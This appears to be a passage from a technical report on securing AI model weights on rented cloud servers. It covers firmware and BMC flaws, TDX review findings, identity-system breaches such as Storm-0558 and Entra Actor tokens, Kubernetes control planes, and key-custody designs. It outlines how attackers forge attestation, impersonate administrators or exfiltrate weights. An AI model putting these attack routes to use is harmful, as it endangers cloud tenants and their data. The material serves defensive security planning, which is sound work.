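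In September 2025, CISA recorded no exploitation of CVE-2025-7937, according to the vulnerability database GCVE (2025). The Hacker News (2025) reports severity scores of 6.6 and 6.4 for the September flaws. The scores are moderate partly because an attacker needs administrator access to the BMC. A lab worried about its operator should take the flaws more seriously, because the operator's staff already have that access.

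Ivanov judges the final fixes effective and found that they also block downgrades to vulnerable versions. He is concerned, however, that Supermicro still signs with the same key and that on one board the new checks run in the BMC's ordinary operating system instead of its protected area. Someone with full control of that BMC might be able to bypass them.

On servers where the BMC can rewrite the BIOS, an attacker who controls the BMC could install the kind of altered BIOS that Fabricked requires. Control of the BMC alone does not decrypt a confidential machine's memory. The attacker would still need to control the hypervisor, and a board that starts only a signed BIOS should block the attempt.

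### Accepting or refusing updates

With each update, a lab that pins firmware versions has to choose between keeping known flaws and installing code that nobody at the lab has read. The update also may not work properly, as Supermicro's customers found. Eclypsium could not tell whether the MegaRAC flaw came from an incomplete fix for a similar 2023 flaw or from an unrelated change.

Even so, refusing updates is usually riskier than accepting them. In August 2026, Google Cloud reported further TDX flaws that could let a malicious host bypass attestation checks or decrypt protected memory. A lab that had approved Intel's February fixes and then stopped updating would probably have been exposed to these flaws.

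Updates can also fix flaws that the vendor has not yet announced. Judging by the version numbers in stack.watch's *Hardware* (2026), the AMD packages that fixed Fabricked also fixed CVE-2025-61971, a second missing lock on memory routing. That flaw became public only in May 2026, a month after Fabricked. A lab that skipped the update because it considered Fabricked unimportant would also have missed the fix for the second flaw.

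AI is making old firmware riskier to keep. Moore used language models to help examine 282 firmware versions from 40 vendors, and the project produced 123 confirmed findings. Attackers can use language models the same way. To issue a malicious update with a valid signature, by contrast, an attacker normally has to compromise the vendor first.

The lab should want the operator to quickly update firmware that confidential computing already treats as hostile, such as the BIOS or BMC. New code there adds little risk to secrecy, while an old version may let outsiders in. Updates to microcode, the TDX module or GPU firmware need more care because they change the code that protects the weights. The lab can first run them on servers that hold no weights. This would catch an update that breaks something, but probably not a well-hidden backdoor.

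### Firmware left by an earlier tenant

A lab that leases a bare-metal server avoids the operator's hypervisor but may inherit firmware from previous customers. In 2018, Eclypsium tested this on IBM's SoftLayer cloud. Its researchers rented a server, changed one bit in a comment in the BMC firmware and added an administrator account. They then returned the server and rented more until they got the same one back, which they identified by its serial number.

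Eclypsium reported in 2019 that IBM's cleaning process had removed the account but left the altered firmware in place. The BMC's root password was also unchanged, and the previous customer's logs remained. A real attacker could have left malicious code for the next customer. Eclypsium noted that attackers could similarly hide code in the firmware of drives and network cards.

IBM called the problem low severity, while Eclypsium scored it 9.3 out of 10. TechRadar's *Researchers compromise bare-metal cloud servers* reports that IBM changed its process to reflash all BMC firmware between customers. IBM told The Register (2019) that it had found no sign of malicious use.

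Operators now have better tools for cleaning servers between customers. NVIDIA's open-source server-management software for cloud companies is built on the principle that "the machine is untrustworthy". It validates and updates firmware, wipes servers between customers, and blocks access to the BMC from both the server and the customer's network. These measures make it harder for one customer to leave something behind for the next. But because BMC access is blocked, the lab can't itself inspect or reflash the BMC, so it has to trust the operator that the cleaning worked.

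Mosayyebzadeh, Rudolph and colleagues (2019) designed Bolted, a bare-metal cloud meant to give customers more control. Customers who care most about security can minimize their trust in the provider if they accept a higher price or lower performance, and the researchers say these customers can get protection similar to that of a private data center. But a lab can't add such a system to an existing cloud without the operator's cooperation. On an ordinary bare-metal lease without confidential computing, the lab still has to trust the BIOS and BMC.

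### Measures a lab can demand

Measured boot can show the lab which BIOS a bare-metal server started with, if the lab has the server maker's hashes to compare against. The lab needs the signed evidence itself, since an operator's dashboard showing that the check passed proves little. Measured boot often leaves out the BMC, which may be able to change the BIOS later. Measured boot is still worth demanding alongside confidential computing because it covers the BIOS, which an SEV-SNP report omits.

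**Minimum versions** work well for trusted firmware. AMD's bulletin on Fabricked gives the lowest safe version for each affected processor series, and a key service can enforce it automatically. The lab should repeat the check while its machines are running, because operators can load some AMD firmware and microcode without a restart, as *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes. The paper also presents a software-only attack that extracts the secret behind the attestation keys on AMD's third-generation EPYC chips. An attacker with that secret could sign a report showing a safe version for a server without the fix, so a minimum version is weak evidence for those chips.

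**Reflashing between tenants** removes most leftover implants if the old firmware does not control the process. Moore cites iLOBleed, malware found in HPE BMCs in 2021, which faked upgrades while remaining in place. The operator should write the clean image directly to the chip, not through the BMC's own update function, and read it back to check it. The contract should also cover network cards and drives.

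**An isolated management network** is the best defense against outsiders who exploit flaws like the one in MegaRAC. Moore's 2026 scan found 83,659 BMCs on the public internet, so operators evidently can't be relied on to isolate them unprompted. Of the 40,634 devices that answered an older management protocol, 59 percent gave strangers a value they could use to guess a password offline. The protocol requires this, so no patch can remove it.

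Isolation can fail in less obvious ways. Some BMCs share a network port with the server, which puts them on the server's network even if the operator's diagram shows a separate one. On many servers, software with full privileges can also send commands to the BMC internally without a password. The lab should require a dedicated port, a block on internal commands, and rules that stop BMCs from connecting to one another. The BMCs will still be reachable by the operator's own administrators, who need that access to run the servers.

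## Open root-of-trust chips and outside firmware review

A lab that approves firmware by its hash has usually been unable to read the code itself. Some vendors now let outsiders inspect that code, and a few projects publish the design of the security hardware that measures it. Outside inspection has removed serious flaws, so it reduces how much a lab has to trust chip vendors. But on a rented server with Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs, some of the most important parts are still closed, and the vendors hold the signing keys.

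### Caliptra

Caliptra is an open-source root of trust that chip designers build into a larger chip, such as a processor, GPU or drive controller. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA started the project in 2022. Microsoft's *Delivering consistency and transparency for cloud hardware security* presents Caliptra as a way to produce cryptographic proof of the hardware protections around confidential workloads.

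Caliptra hashes firmware and configuration, signs the hashes with a key unique to the chip, and reports them for attestation (Google, 2024). Because it is inside the chip, it is harder to attack than a separate security chip, which has to check firmware over a motherboard connection that someone with access to the board can tamper with.

Caliptra's specification, chip design and firmware are all public, according to *Caliptra* (2025), a slide deck from the CHIPS Alliance, which hosts the project. Anyone can contribute, but the four founding companies decide major technical issues. The rest of the chip that contains Caliptra can remain secret.

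It is hard to tell which server chips on sale in late 2026 contain Caliptra. The specification calls it a "committed intercept" for Google's and Microsoft's own cloud chips and for AMD's server chips, which means the companies plan to include it. Microsoft wrote in October 2025 that adoption was already broad. A lab should ask its operator which chips have it, and then request attestation evidence from those chips.

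NVIDIA helped found Caliptra, but the B200s in the running example start from NVIDIA's own root of trust. *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, in the Linux kernel documentation, describes this root of trust as a dedicated processor inside the GPU that runs fixed code before any other firmware is allowed to start.

### OpenTitan

OpenTitan is an open design for a root of trust that can be a separate chip on the motherboard. Google and its partners developed it over seven years, and the nonprofit lowRISC maintains it. It provides secure boot, stores keys and performs cryptographic operations.

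Google uses the design in its Titan chips. A Titan chip sits between the memory that stores a server's boot firmware and the components that load it, including the BMC and the main processor. It gives the machine a cryptographic identity and helps ensure that only signed boot code runs. It can also block old versions that Google has revoked.

The Taiwanese company Nuvoton makes the first production OpenTitan chip. Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (March 2026) reported that the chip was shipping in Chromebooks and that Google expected to deploy it in its data centers later that year. A lab renting servers with the chip could read its design, but Google would own the chip and decide which firmware it accepts.

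### Reviews under S.A.F.E.

Most server firmware is not open source, so outsiders can review it only with the vendor's permission. Cloud companies have long paid for such reviews and kept the results private. In 2023, Microsoft and Google helped the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares data-center designs, set up a shared review program called S.A.F.E.

The Open Compute Project's *Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement* (2023) sets out rules for outside firmware review. The device vendor picks a review firm that the program's technical committee has approved, and the two agree on the review's scope. The reviewers read the source code, the vendor fixes the problems they find, and the reviewers check the fixes.

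The committee judges review firms mainly by their sample reports. A new firm spends a year on probation, and later approvals last one to three years. A firm may not be controlled by a company it audits or affiliated with a seller of exploits. Even so, the vendor chooses the firm, which gives the firm a commercial reason to avoid upsetting the vendor.

Reviews come in three scopes, each building on the one before:

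- Scope 1 covers the code and architecture, including secure boot, leftover debugging functions and hard-coded passwords.
- Scope 2 adds the boundaries between components, including TEEs and encrypted connections.
- Scope 3 adds resistance to physical attacks, such as disturbing a chip's power supply to make it skip an instruction.

A lab should look for at least a scope 2 review of any firmware that handles readable weights, because a scope 1 review does not fully test the isolation that confidential computing depends on.

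The review firm signs a short public report that identifies the firmware by its hash and lists each vulnerability with a severity score and a brief summary. The vendor keeps the detailed report and can withhold a finding from the public one, typically for up to 90 days, while it prepares a fix.

A short report does not certify good security. *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to* (Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson, 2025) explains that nobody passes or fails a review and that the review firm publishes a report only if the vendor asks. If a product has no report, a lab therefore can't tell whether anyone reviewed it. The firm can also refuse to issue a report if the vendor did not provide enough information.

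*OCP-SAFE, a systematic hardware security appraisal framework* (Bryankel, 2023) names as early participants AMD, with a trial report for its MI300X GPUs, and SK hynix, with a report for a data-center drive. In 2024, AMI completed reviews of the "Community Edition" of its BIOS and of its MegaRAC BMC software. The MegaRAC review may not cover the version on a lab's own server, which may be a different edition.

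### Matching a reviewed hash to a running server

The hash in the short report lets a lab connect a review to the firmware on its server:

1. The lab requests a fresh attestation report from the device and reads the firmware hashes in it. For example, NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists a 64-byte hash for one part of a ConnectX-8 network card's firmware, and NVIDIA publishes the expected value.
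2. The lab finds the short report for that product and firmware version and checks the signature. It should get the review firm's public key from the firm itself, because the program stores the key next to the report.
3. The lab reads the scope and the list of known flaws, and decides whether it can accept them.
4. The lab compares the hashes. If one covers a whole update file and the other only a component, the lab also needs a manifest, a list of the components and their hashes. The program added support for manifests in October 2024.
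5. The lab adds the attested hash to the list that its key service accepts.

Every update changes the hash, and the program requires a review of every production version, so the lab needs a new report each time. Reviewers can concentrate on what changed, but a lab that insists on reviewed firmware may still have to wait while a published flaw remains unpatched on its servers.

S.A.F.E. and attestation still require trust in the vendor, although Bryankel argues that together they remove the need to trust any single entity. The vendor's hardware produces the measurement, so someone who extracts a device's attestation key can report any reviewed hash. The vendor also supplies both the source code and the finished firmware, so unless the reviewers compile the code themselves and get the same hash, they rely on the vendor's word that the two match.

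The match could become more precise. BMC firmware normally ships as one signed file, so the many software packages inside it are not visible individually. CHIPS Alliance (2026) lists a conference talk by engineers from Microsoft and KonaSense on recording each package in a public log and attesting it separately. A lab could then see which packages had changed since the last review.

### What the TDX reviews found

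Google and Microsoft have each published a detailed review of Intel's TDX, done with Intel's help. Intel gave both teams the source code for the TDX module and for the loaders that check and start it.

| | Google, 2023 | Microsoft, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| TDX version | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Duration | 9 months | 4 months |
| Possible attack vectors examined | 81 | 29 |
| Confirmed issues | 10 | 6 |
| Further hardening measures | 5 made | 15 recommended |
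| MCHECK source code | Not available | Out of scope |

The flaw that *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) Security Review* (Aktas, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) describes as the most serious was in a TDX loader, which mishandled interrupts as it left its privileged mode. An attacker's code could therefore run in that mode and take over TDX. Intel scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10 and resolved all ten issues from the review before the processors went into production.

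Only two of the ten were memory-safety errors, the kind that a safer programming language could prevent. Most were logic errors, which the team attributed to the complexity of Intel's processors and of TDX itself. The team had no test machines and could not review the hardware. It also did not explore the idea that a hostile BMC that controls the server's power might be able to make the processor skip a security check.

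In *Technical Report of Joint Security Review by Microsoft and Intel*, Hania, Villard and colleagues (2024) on the Microsoft team describe an emulator they built to run the TDX module without TDX hardware. They later published the emulator. Four of the six vulnerabilities they found involved live migration.

One of these let an operator forge attestation. The operator could start migrating its own machine with a malicious migration helper and so obtain the session key. It could then replace that machine's recorded identity with that of the lab's machine and complete the migration. The lab's key service would have accepted the operator's machine and sent it the key to the weights. Refusing migratable machines would not have helped, because the operator could also change the record to mark the machine as non-migratable. Intel fixed this in version 1.5.05.

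Another flaw involved a processor feature that logs the instructions a program executes. A malicious hypervisor could make logging start while the TDX module was still running and direct the log into the module's memory. The hypervisor could then overwrite the module and take it over by controlling what the processor logged.

In an outside review under S.A.F.E., two NCC Group consultants spent a total of 30 person-days on the boot code and firmware of Caliptra, an open design (NCC Group, 2023). When the firm checked the fixes, it found one new issue.

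Fraunhofer AISEC, a German research institute, tested OpenTitan and described the work in *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust*. Its staff exposed the silicon, used lasers to induce errors, and tried to extract keys by measuring side channels. The institute's *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)* reports that the work led to several hardening measures.

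### How much remains unfound

The 2023 review of TDX confirmed about 1.1 issues per month and the 2024 review 1.5. Google's later review, published in 2026, found five vulnerabilities in five months. The teams, tools and code differed, so these rates are only a rough guide, but they don't show the decline expected if TDX were nearly free of flaws.

The clearest case is live migration, where Google's engineers found a flaw that gave the operator complete control of a migratable machine, even though Microsoft's team had already examined the code closely. Microsoft's team may have missed the flaw, or Intel may have introduced it afterwards. Either way, a lab can't safely assume the code is free of flaws.

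The overlap between two reviews can help estimate how many flaws both missed. Suppose two teams independently review the same code. One finds six flaws, the other finds five, and three flaws are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's flaws, so its five are probably about half of a total of about ten. Together the teams found eight different flaws, so about two remain.

This calculation doesn't work for the published TDX reviews, because Intel fixed each team's findings before the next team started. But Google's later review included a partial substitute. Of the 14 speculative-execution flaws that its engineers confirmed with Gemini's help, Intel had already fixed nine, or 64 percent. The share of all such flaws that Intel had fixed is probably lower, since flaws that are hard for Intel to find are likely to be hard for Gemini too.

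A lab should therefore plan for undiscovered flaws even in well-reviewed firmware. Review still helps, because each flaw Intel fixes is one fewer for an attacker to find.

### Whether the chip matches the published design

A published design doesn't prove that the factory built the chip from it. Someone at the chip designer or the factory could add a few circuits that leak a key, and reading the source code would not reveal them. Even honest manufacturers have to turn the readable design into a physical layout, and this step usually depends on confidential information from the factory.

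Imaging is the best way to check that a manufactured chip matches its design. A laboratory removes the chip's layers one at a time, photographs each under an electron microscope and compares the images with the layout. Fraunhofer AISEC opened OpenTitan chips to test them against attacks, not to compare them with the design.

Imaging destroys the chip, so it only provides evidence about other chips from the same production run. It works well if an attacker altered the whole run but badly if the attacker targeted one customer. If 8 GPUs in a fleet of 10,000 are altered, a lab that destroys 20 at random has only about a 1.6 percent chance of finding one. A lab that rents its GPUs would also need the operator's permission to destroy them. Less destructive inspection at delivery is a hardware supply chain topic.

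### Firmware after boot

A root of trust such as Caliptra mainly shows which firmware a chip loaded. The recorded hashes may remain correct even if an attacker later exploits a flaw in that firmware. In a GPU, most of the circuits and firmware that handle the weights are outside the root of trust, so making the root of trust open doesn't make them any more open.

Machine-checked proofs could help here because, unlike a review, they cover every possible input. A developer writes a precise statement, such as "no command from the host can read protected memory", and a computer checks a proof that the code satisfies it. Amazon has produced such a proof for part of its cloud hypervisor.

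Intel's TDX module would be a good candidate because it is small and its source code is public. Google's engineers tried a basic version of this with Frama-C, a tool for analyzing C code. It reported several memory-safety problems, but Swidowski and colleagues inspected them and found that all were false alarms. This was a brief trial of a standard tool, so it is weak evidence of what a dedicated effort could achieve.

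A proof also depends on its model of the hardware. The logging flaw arose because two mechanisms restored the same processor setting at different times. A proof whose model omitted either mechanism would have missed the flaw. Physical attacks and most side channels need separate defenses.

### MCHECK and other closed parts

The most important gap in the TDX reviews is the source code of MCHECK, the Intel routine that checks how the BIOS has configured the processor. Aktas and colleagues warn that a flaw in MCHECK could compromise the whole start-up chain. Intel delivers the routine encrypted inside microcode updates, and Google's reviewers still had no access to the source code in 2025. In their 2023 report, they accept that some of their conclusions are "based on trust".

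Intel could show MCHECK's source code to a review firm in confidence, as S.A.F.E. allows. To confirm that customers receive the code it reviewed, the firm would need a reproducible build. This means fixing the compiler version, file order, timestamps and anything else that can vary, so that the same source code always produces an identical file. The firm could then compile MCHECK and compare the result with the unencrypted version of Intel's release.

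A lab could already try this with the TDX module. Intel publishes the source code, and TDX attestation includes a hash of the module. If the lab compiles the source and gets the same hash, it knows which code is running without relying on Intel's description. It would still need to read the code and trust the compiler.

Publishing MCHECK's source code would not be enough, because TDX attestation identifies microcode by a security version number, which two different builds can share. Intel would also have to add a hash of the microcode to the attestation report.

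### Who holds the signing keys

An open design does not stop the chip's vendor from signing malicious firmware. Dual signing can help, because the chip then accepts firmware only if both the vendor and the owner have signed it. The owner can refuse a suspicious update, and a thief would need to steal keys from both organizations. However, neither the vendor nor the owner can issue an urgent fix alone.

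OpenTitan instead uses ownership transfer, which gives the owner control of the chip. Google prefers this to co-signing because the owner can update the chip without waiting for another company's signature. Ownership transfer reduces reliance on the vendor's signing key, but a thief who steals the owner's key can update the chip without needing a second key.

The operator normally owns a rented server, so it would hold the second key under dual signing. Dual signing would therefore protect the lab against a rogue vendor acting alone, but not against one working with the operator. Under colocation, the lab owns the server and could hold the second key itself. On rented machines, the closest equivalent is the lab's own list of approved firmware hashes.

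Tenants may also gain some control over device identity. Engineers from Google and AMD have developed a specification that lets a data-center operator or its tenant install its own identity certificate on a device. CHIPS Alliance says open-source roots of trust such as Caliptra are expected to adopt it. A lab could then recognize its GPUs by certificates it had issued, instead of keeping a record of their identity keys. The lab would still depend on the vendor when it first enrolled each GPU, because only the vendor's certificate would show that the chip was genuine.

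## Identity systems and control planes

An attacker who can issue valid credentials can use the operator's control plane to copy the lab's storage, with a command that looks the same as one from the lab. The attacker may not need to break the hypervisor or the firmware.

Control planes usually authorize requests by checking a token, a short signed statement that names a user and what that user may do. The operator's identity system signs the token when the user logs in, and other services then check the signature instead of requiring the password again. An attacker who steals the signing key can create a valid token for any user the key covers, and may not need the key if a service checks tokens improperly.

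### What control-plane authority permits

The last column of this table applies when the weights are encrypted in storage and run only in a confidential virtual machine, and the operator does not hold their key.

| Power | On ordinary rented machines | With confidential computing and a key outside the operator's control |
|---|---|---|
| Attach disks | Connect the lab's disk to the attacker's machine and read it | Yields only ciphertext |
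| Copy storage | Send the weights file to another account | Yields only ciphertext |
| Change key policies | Let a new user decrypt the weights | No effect, because the operator's key service lacks the key |
| Replace machine images | Start the next server with software that leaks the weights | The hash changes, so the lab's key service refuses the server |
| Add administrators | Keep access after the stolen credential expires | Keeps only the limited powers in this column |
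| Schedule workloads | Run a malicious program beside the model | Blocked only if protected software checks each program before it starts |

The location of the weights' decryption key matters most. If the operator's key service holds the key, an attacker with an administrator's token can combine the second and third powers in the table to decrypt the weights elsewhere, and the lab's confidential machine would show no sign of the attack.

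### Storm-0558 and the stolen signing key

In May and June 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used forged tokens to read the email of senior US officials. The US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) links the group to China. The group forged the tokens with a stolen signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016. It accessed mail at 22 organizations and in 503 related personal accounts, and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

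Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021 but delayed. That year it also stopped replacing such keys by hand, because the manual process had contributed to a major outage, and it had no automatic process to use instead. The key was meant only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in how Microsoft's email service checked tokens let it give access to business and government accounts too.

The intrusion unfolded as follows:

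- **May 15, 2023:** The group first accessed email, as far as Microsoft could tell. It may have started earlier, because Microsoft normally kept the relevant logs for only 30 days.
- **June 15 and 16:** State Department staff noticed unusual access and told Microsoft.
- **June 24 to 27:** Microsoft invalidated the key, established that the group had used it to forge tokens, and cleared stored data that could have kept the forged credentials working.
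- **July 11:** Microsoft disclosed the intrusion publicly.

The State Department noticed the intrusion because it had paid for premium logging, which recorded each time an application opened a mailbox. Its staff had written an alert for applications that behaved unusually. Few if any other victims had this logging. Microsoft turned it on for the Commerce Department after the intrusion, but could not supply earlier records because it had never collected them.

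Microsoft investigated 46 theories of how the group got the key. When the Board finished its review in March 2024, Microsoft still did not know how the group got it. Microsoft was confident that the group had accessed only email, but the key could also have given the group access to other applications that accepted tokens signed with it.

### Actor tokens in Entra ID

A flaw found in 2025 in Entra ID, Microsoft's identity system, would have given an attacker control of customers' cloud resources as well as their email. Entra ID gives each customer a separate directory of users and permissions, called a tenant. Some Microsoft services used undocumented "Actor tokens" to act on a user's behalf when communicating with one another. *One Token to rule them all*, by the security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema, describes how one of these tokens from his own test tenant let him into others.

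A service with an Actor token could attach an unsigned statement naming any user to act as. An old Microsoft interface accepted the token and statement without checking whether the token came from that user's directory, so an attacker could impersonate a Global Admin, who holds the most powerful role, at almost any customer. Global Admins can grant themselves rights over everything the customer rents in Azure, including storage and machines.

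Actor tokens bypassed customers' login rules, and nobody could revoke one during its 24-hour lifetime, so customers could not have protected themselves with stricter settings.

Mollema reported the flaw on July 14, 2025, and Microsoft fixed it worldwide three days later. On August 6, Microsoft further restricted who could obtain the tokens. On September 4, it published the flaw as CVE-2025-55241 and said customers did not need to act, according to SecurityWeek's *All Microsoft Entra Tenants Were Exposed to Silent Compromise*. Mollema published the details on September 17.

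An attacker could have read a customer's directory without leaving a record in the customer's logs. Changes, such as adding an administrator, usually did leave a record, so a careful lab could have noticed a change that none of its staff had made. The record showed the account name of the impersonated administrator but the display name of a Microsoft service such as Exchange. Mollema published a search for this mismatch, but only two months after the fix, so it could not help a lab that had already deleted its July logs.

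Microsoft found no sign of abuse in its internal data. Customers cannot verify this themselves, at least for attackers who only read data. There is no public evidence that anyone took model weights in either case.

### Limiting what one credential can open

If each signing key had covered fewer customers, the damage would probably have been smaller in both cases. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommends a separate key for each customer, and Oracle's cloud already requires one. Mollema thinks the Actor token attack probably could not have crossed from Microsoft's public cloud into its national clouds, which use their own signing keys.

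The Board also recommends that cloud providers replace keys automatically and often, tie each token to a particular session or request, and record every token they issue. A service can then reject any token missing from the record, even if its signature is valid. Google had already rebuilt its identity system to work this way where possible.

A lab should ask its operator which of these controls it uses, and demand logs of all access to the lab's data, including access by the operator. The Board wants providers to supply such logs at no extra charge and keep them for at least six months. These controls make the operator's identity system more trustworthy, but it remains in the TCB.

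### What a Kubernetes administrator can do to a job

Many labs also depend on Kubernetes, which adds a second control plane. In Kubernetes, a server is called a node, and a pod is a group of containers that always run together on one node.

The built-in cluster-admin role gives "effectively unlimited access to the cluster", according to Red Hat's *5 kubernetes rbac mistakes you must avoid*. Besides opening a command line inside a running container, someone with that role could:

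- start a malicious container beside the model server to look for decrypted keys in shared memory;
- read any key that the lab has stored in Kubernetes' own secret store;
- give a malicious pod the identity of the lab's pod, so that an ordinary key service sends it the lab's key;
- add a node they control and move the job there;
- redirect traffic between pods, or stop the job.

Even when each node runs as a confidential virtual machine, the Kubernetes agent inside it still accepts commands from the control plane outside, so an administrator can use it to start a malicious container within the protected memory. Kubernetes can keep an audit log of actions in the cluster, but on a managed service the operator runs the software that produces the log.

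### How C8s limits the Kubernetes control plane

C8s is a version of Kubernetes that treats its control plane as hostile. Asad, McClurg and Andrade (2026), in *C8s*, describe it as compatible with the managed Kubernetes services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, where customers can't inspect the control plane. The control plane still schedules jobs, but software inside the confidential machines decides what may run and who may receive keys:

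1. Before a container starts, this software checks its image against a signed list of approved hashes or against a signing key that the customer registered earlier. It refuses anything else.
2. A certificate service, which runs in its own confidential machine, checks each pod's attestation and issues a certificate that lasts for hours. Pods talk only to others that have such a certificate, so a rogue node can't join in.
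3. When a pod needs the key to the weights, the certificate service forwards its attestation to a key service that the lab runs. The lab's service checks the evidence itself and encrypts the key so that only that pod can open it. The certificate service relays the result without being able to read it.

C8s also offers a fallback for labs whose key service cannot encrypt a key for a particular pod. In that mode, the certificate service briefly handles the unencrypted key, so labs should avoid the fallback for model weights.

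The protected boundary can surround one pod or a whole node. The paper calls the pod-level boundary the default, but Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes the node-level boundary as the company's main mode. With a node-level boundary, only Linux separates the pods on a node, so an attacker in one pod might exploit a Linux flaw to reach another. A pod-level boundary prevents this, but then pods can't share a GPU. That restriction would hardly matter in the running example, where one model uses all eight GPUs.

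In the paper, the cluster's operator signs the list of approved images and verifies the certificate service by hand when the cluster is first set up. If the lab lets the company that owns the machines do these jobs, the company could approve an image that copies out the weights. The lab should do both jobs itself, or use the option in which pods accept only images signed with the customer's key.

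In Asad and colleagues' design, an attacker who compromised the control plane could still exploit a flaw in an approved image. They acknowledge this elsewhere, but are too optimistic when they say that a compromised control plane could only deny service. They also trust the company that houses the hardware not to attack it physically, even though they distrust the same company as the hypervisor's operator. Their paper does not report any attempt to break the design.

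### Moving key release out of the operator's identity system

The best defense against a forged administrator is a key service that the operator's credentials cannot control. The service releases the key based on attestation, regardless of which user the operator's identity system lists as the requester.

Even on a separate machine, the service needs its own accounts, preferably with hardware login keys. If the lab's staff log in to it with accounts from the operator's identity system, a forged token could let an attacker in there too. Staff should not be able to recover the service's accounts through email that the operator hosts, since Storm-0558 shows that an attacker with a signing key may be able to read it.

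NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* sets out a useful division of roles for confidential Kubernetes clusters. These are the four roles that matter most for the weights:

| Party | Controls | Trusted for | Should not have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Weights, serving software and the list of approved measurements | Defining the approved software | Administration of the infrastructure |
| Platform operator | Servers, firmware, cluster, network and storage | Availability and correct operation | Readable weights, model keys or decrypted memory |
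| Confidential-computing software provider | Protected system software and attestation tools | Correct code and prompt fixes | Readable weights |
| Key-release authority | Reference values, release policy and key storage | Enforcing the policy and keeping audit records | Administration of the cluster, by default |

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* for confidential virtual machines divides the roles in almost the same way. The lab is the model provider and must choose the key-release authority. If it chooses the operator, the separation between roles depends on the operator's internal rules, and a compromise of the operator could defeat both roles at once. The lab can instead release the keys itself or hire a third company as custodian.

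### The Weight Custody Manifest

OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, released a draft standard for such arrangements in September 2026. Its Weight Custody Manifest is a file that identifies a set of weights and lists the software and hardware evidence required to unlock them. The model's builder and the custodian both sign it, and the custodian runs the key service. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, by OPAQUE's Imran Siddique, explains the design.

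The key service accepts only a manifest it was set up in advance to recognize. Otherwise, an attacker could write a permissive manifest, sign it with two keys of their own and submit it. Model servers must also renew their permission regularly, and a server whose permission lapses must stop serving and erase its key. The lab can use this to withdraw access, provided the serving software erases the key.

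In the public demonstration, the key service released a key to software with an approved measurement and refused one to altered software, but the attestation evidence was synthetic and the key was a placeholder. Pogorelec (2026) adds in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that the key service and the model server's logic ran in one ordinary program. The standard's 91 public tests skip the cryptographic check of GPU evidence.

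The demonstration therefore supports the logic of the release policy but does not show whether the hardware would protect a real model. OPAQUE says it also ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel confidential servers in two public clouds.

### Two-person approval and split keys

The two signatures on a manifest prevent either company from changing the policy alone. A lab that runs its own key service can apply the same principle to its staff. To approve a new version of its serving software, for example:

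1. One engineer proposes adding the new version's hash to the approved list.
2. A second engineer reviews the changes, builds the software independently and checks that the hash matches.
3. Each signs the proposal with a key on their own hardware device.
4. The key service accepts the change only if both signatures are valid, and records it in a log that neither engineer can alter.

The rule must also cover restoring backups and changing the list of approvers or the number of signatures required. Otherwise, one administrator could lower the requirement to a single signature and then approve anything.

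Suppose five people can approve changes, and a thief has an independent 1 percent chance each year of bribing or hacking each of them. If one approval is enough, the thief has a 4.9 percent chance (1 − 0.99⁵) of getting it in a given year. If changes need two approvals, the chance falls to about 0.1 percent. The benefit is smaller if all five people use the same laptop management system, because one break-in could then compromise them all.

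Two-person approval protects the policy, but someone who controls the machine holding the key might be able to read the key directly. A custodian that runs the key service could do this even though it cannot change the manifest alone. The lab can prevent this by splitting the key between two services.

To split a key *k*, the lab generates a random number *a* of the same length and computes *b* = *k* ⊕ *a*, where ⊕ compares two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 where the bits differ and 0 where they match. One service stores *a* and the other stores *b*. Neither service can learn anything about *k* from its share alone. Each service checks the confidential machine's attestation before sending its share, and the machine computes *a* ⊕ *b* to recover *k*.

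The lab should run the two services on separate systems with different administrators, and generate the key inside a TEE so that nobody sees the whole key. Splitting the key makes outages more likely, because no new server can load the weights if either service is down.

### What the operator can still do

The operator can deny service by deleting the lab's pods, blocking its network or refusing to start its machines. NVIDIA explicitly trusts the operator for availability.

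Encryption hides users' prompts and the model's answers, but the operator can still see who connects, when and how often. C8s supports an optional relay that separates users' addresses from their requests. The relay protects users' privacy more than it protects the model weights.

The operator could launch an old version of the approved software that has a known flaw, if that version's hash is still on the approved list. It could also start the current version with different settings, such as a debugging option that writes sensitive data to a log. The lab should remove old hashes promptly and make its key service check the startup settings. Confidential AI says C8s will withhold the key if the image is right but its startup arguments are wrong.

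The operator could also start an extra copy of the model. The copy would be genuine, so it would pass attestation. The operator still couldn't read the weights, but it could use the model without permission or train an imitation on its answers. To prevent this, the lab can release keys only for launches it has scheduled and have the serving software reject requests that lack the lab's own authorization.

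### The lab's own administrators

These measures move power from the operator's administrators to the lab's. An administrator who can approve software could approve a version that copies out the weights, and attestation would then correctly confirm that the server is running approved software. NVIDIA's threat model does not cover a malicious image from the model provider or a compromised key-release administrator.

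The lab therefore now relies on its own key service and the people who run it for secrecy, rather than on the operator's control plane, but it still relies on the operator for availability. The lab already has to trust some of its staff with the weights, so this change need not add many people to the TCB, and it removes everyone who can issue or forge the operator's credentials.

The lab still has to protect its key service better than the operator protects its identity system. That may be difficult, since the reported security reviews put two leading labs no higher than SL3. At a minimum, no single person should be able to both approve software and administer the key service, and the lab should apply two-person approval before it puts a real key in it.

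## Cloud staff access and how claims about it are checked

A separate key service stops a forged administrator, but the operator's engineers also maintain the host software beneath the lab's virtual machine. Without confidential computing, that software can reach readable weights. Cloud companies usually answer that their staff have no access to customer data, which can mean any of three things:

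- **Staff may not look.** The operator has a rule against it. The rule protects the weights only if staff obey it, or expect the operator to catch them if they don't.
- **Staff cannot look with existing tools.** No login, debugging function or administrative command exposes customer memory. This has to hold on every server, even in an emergency, and one forgotten maintenance tool makes it false.
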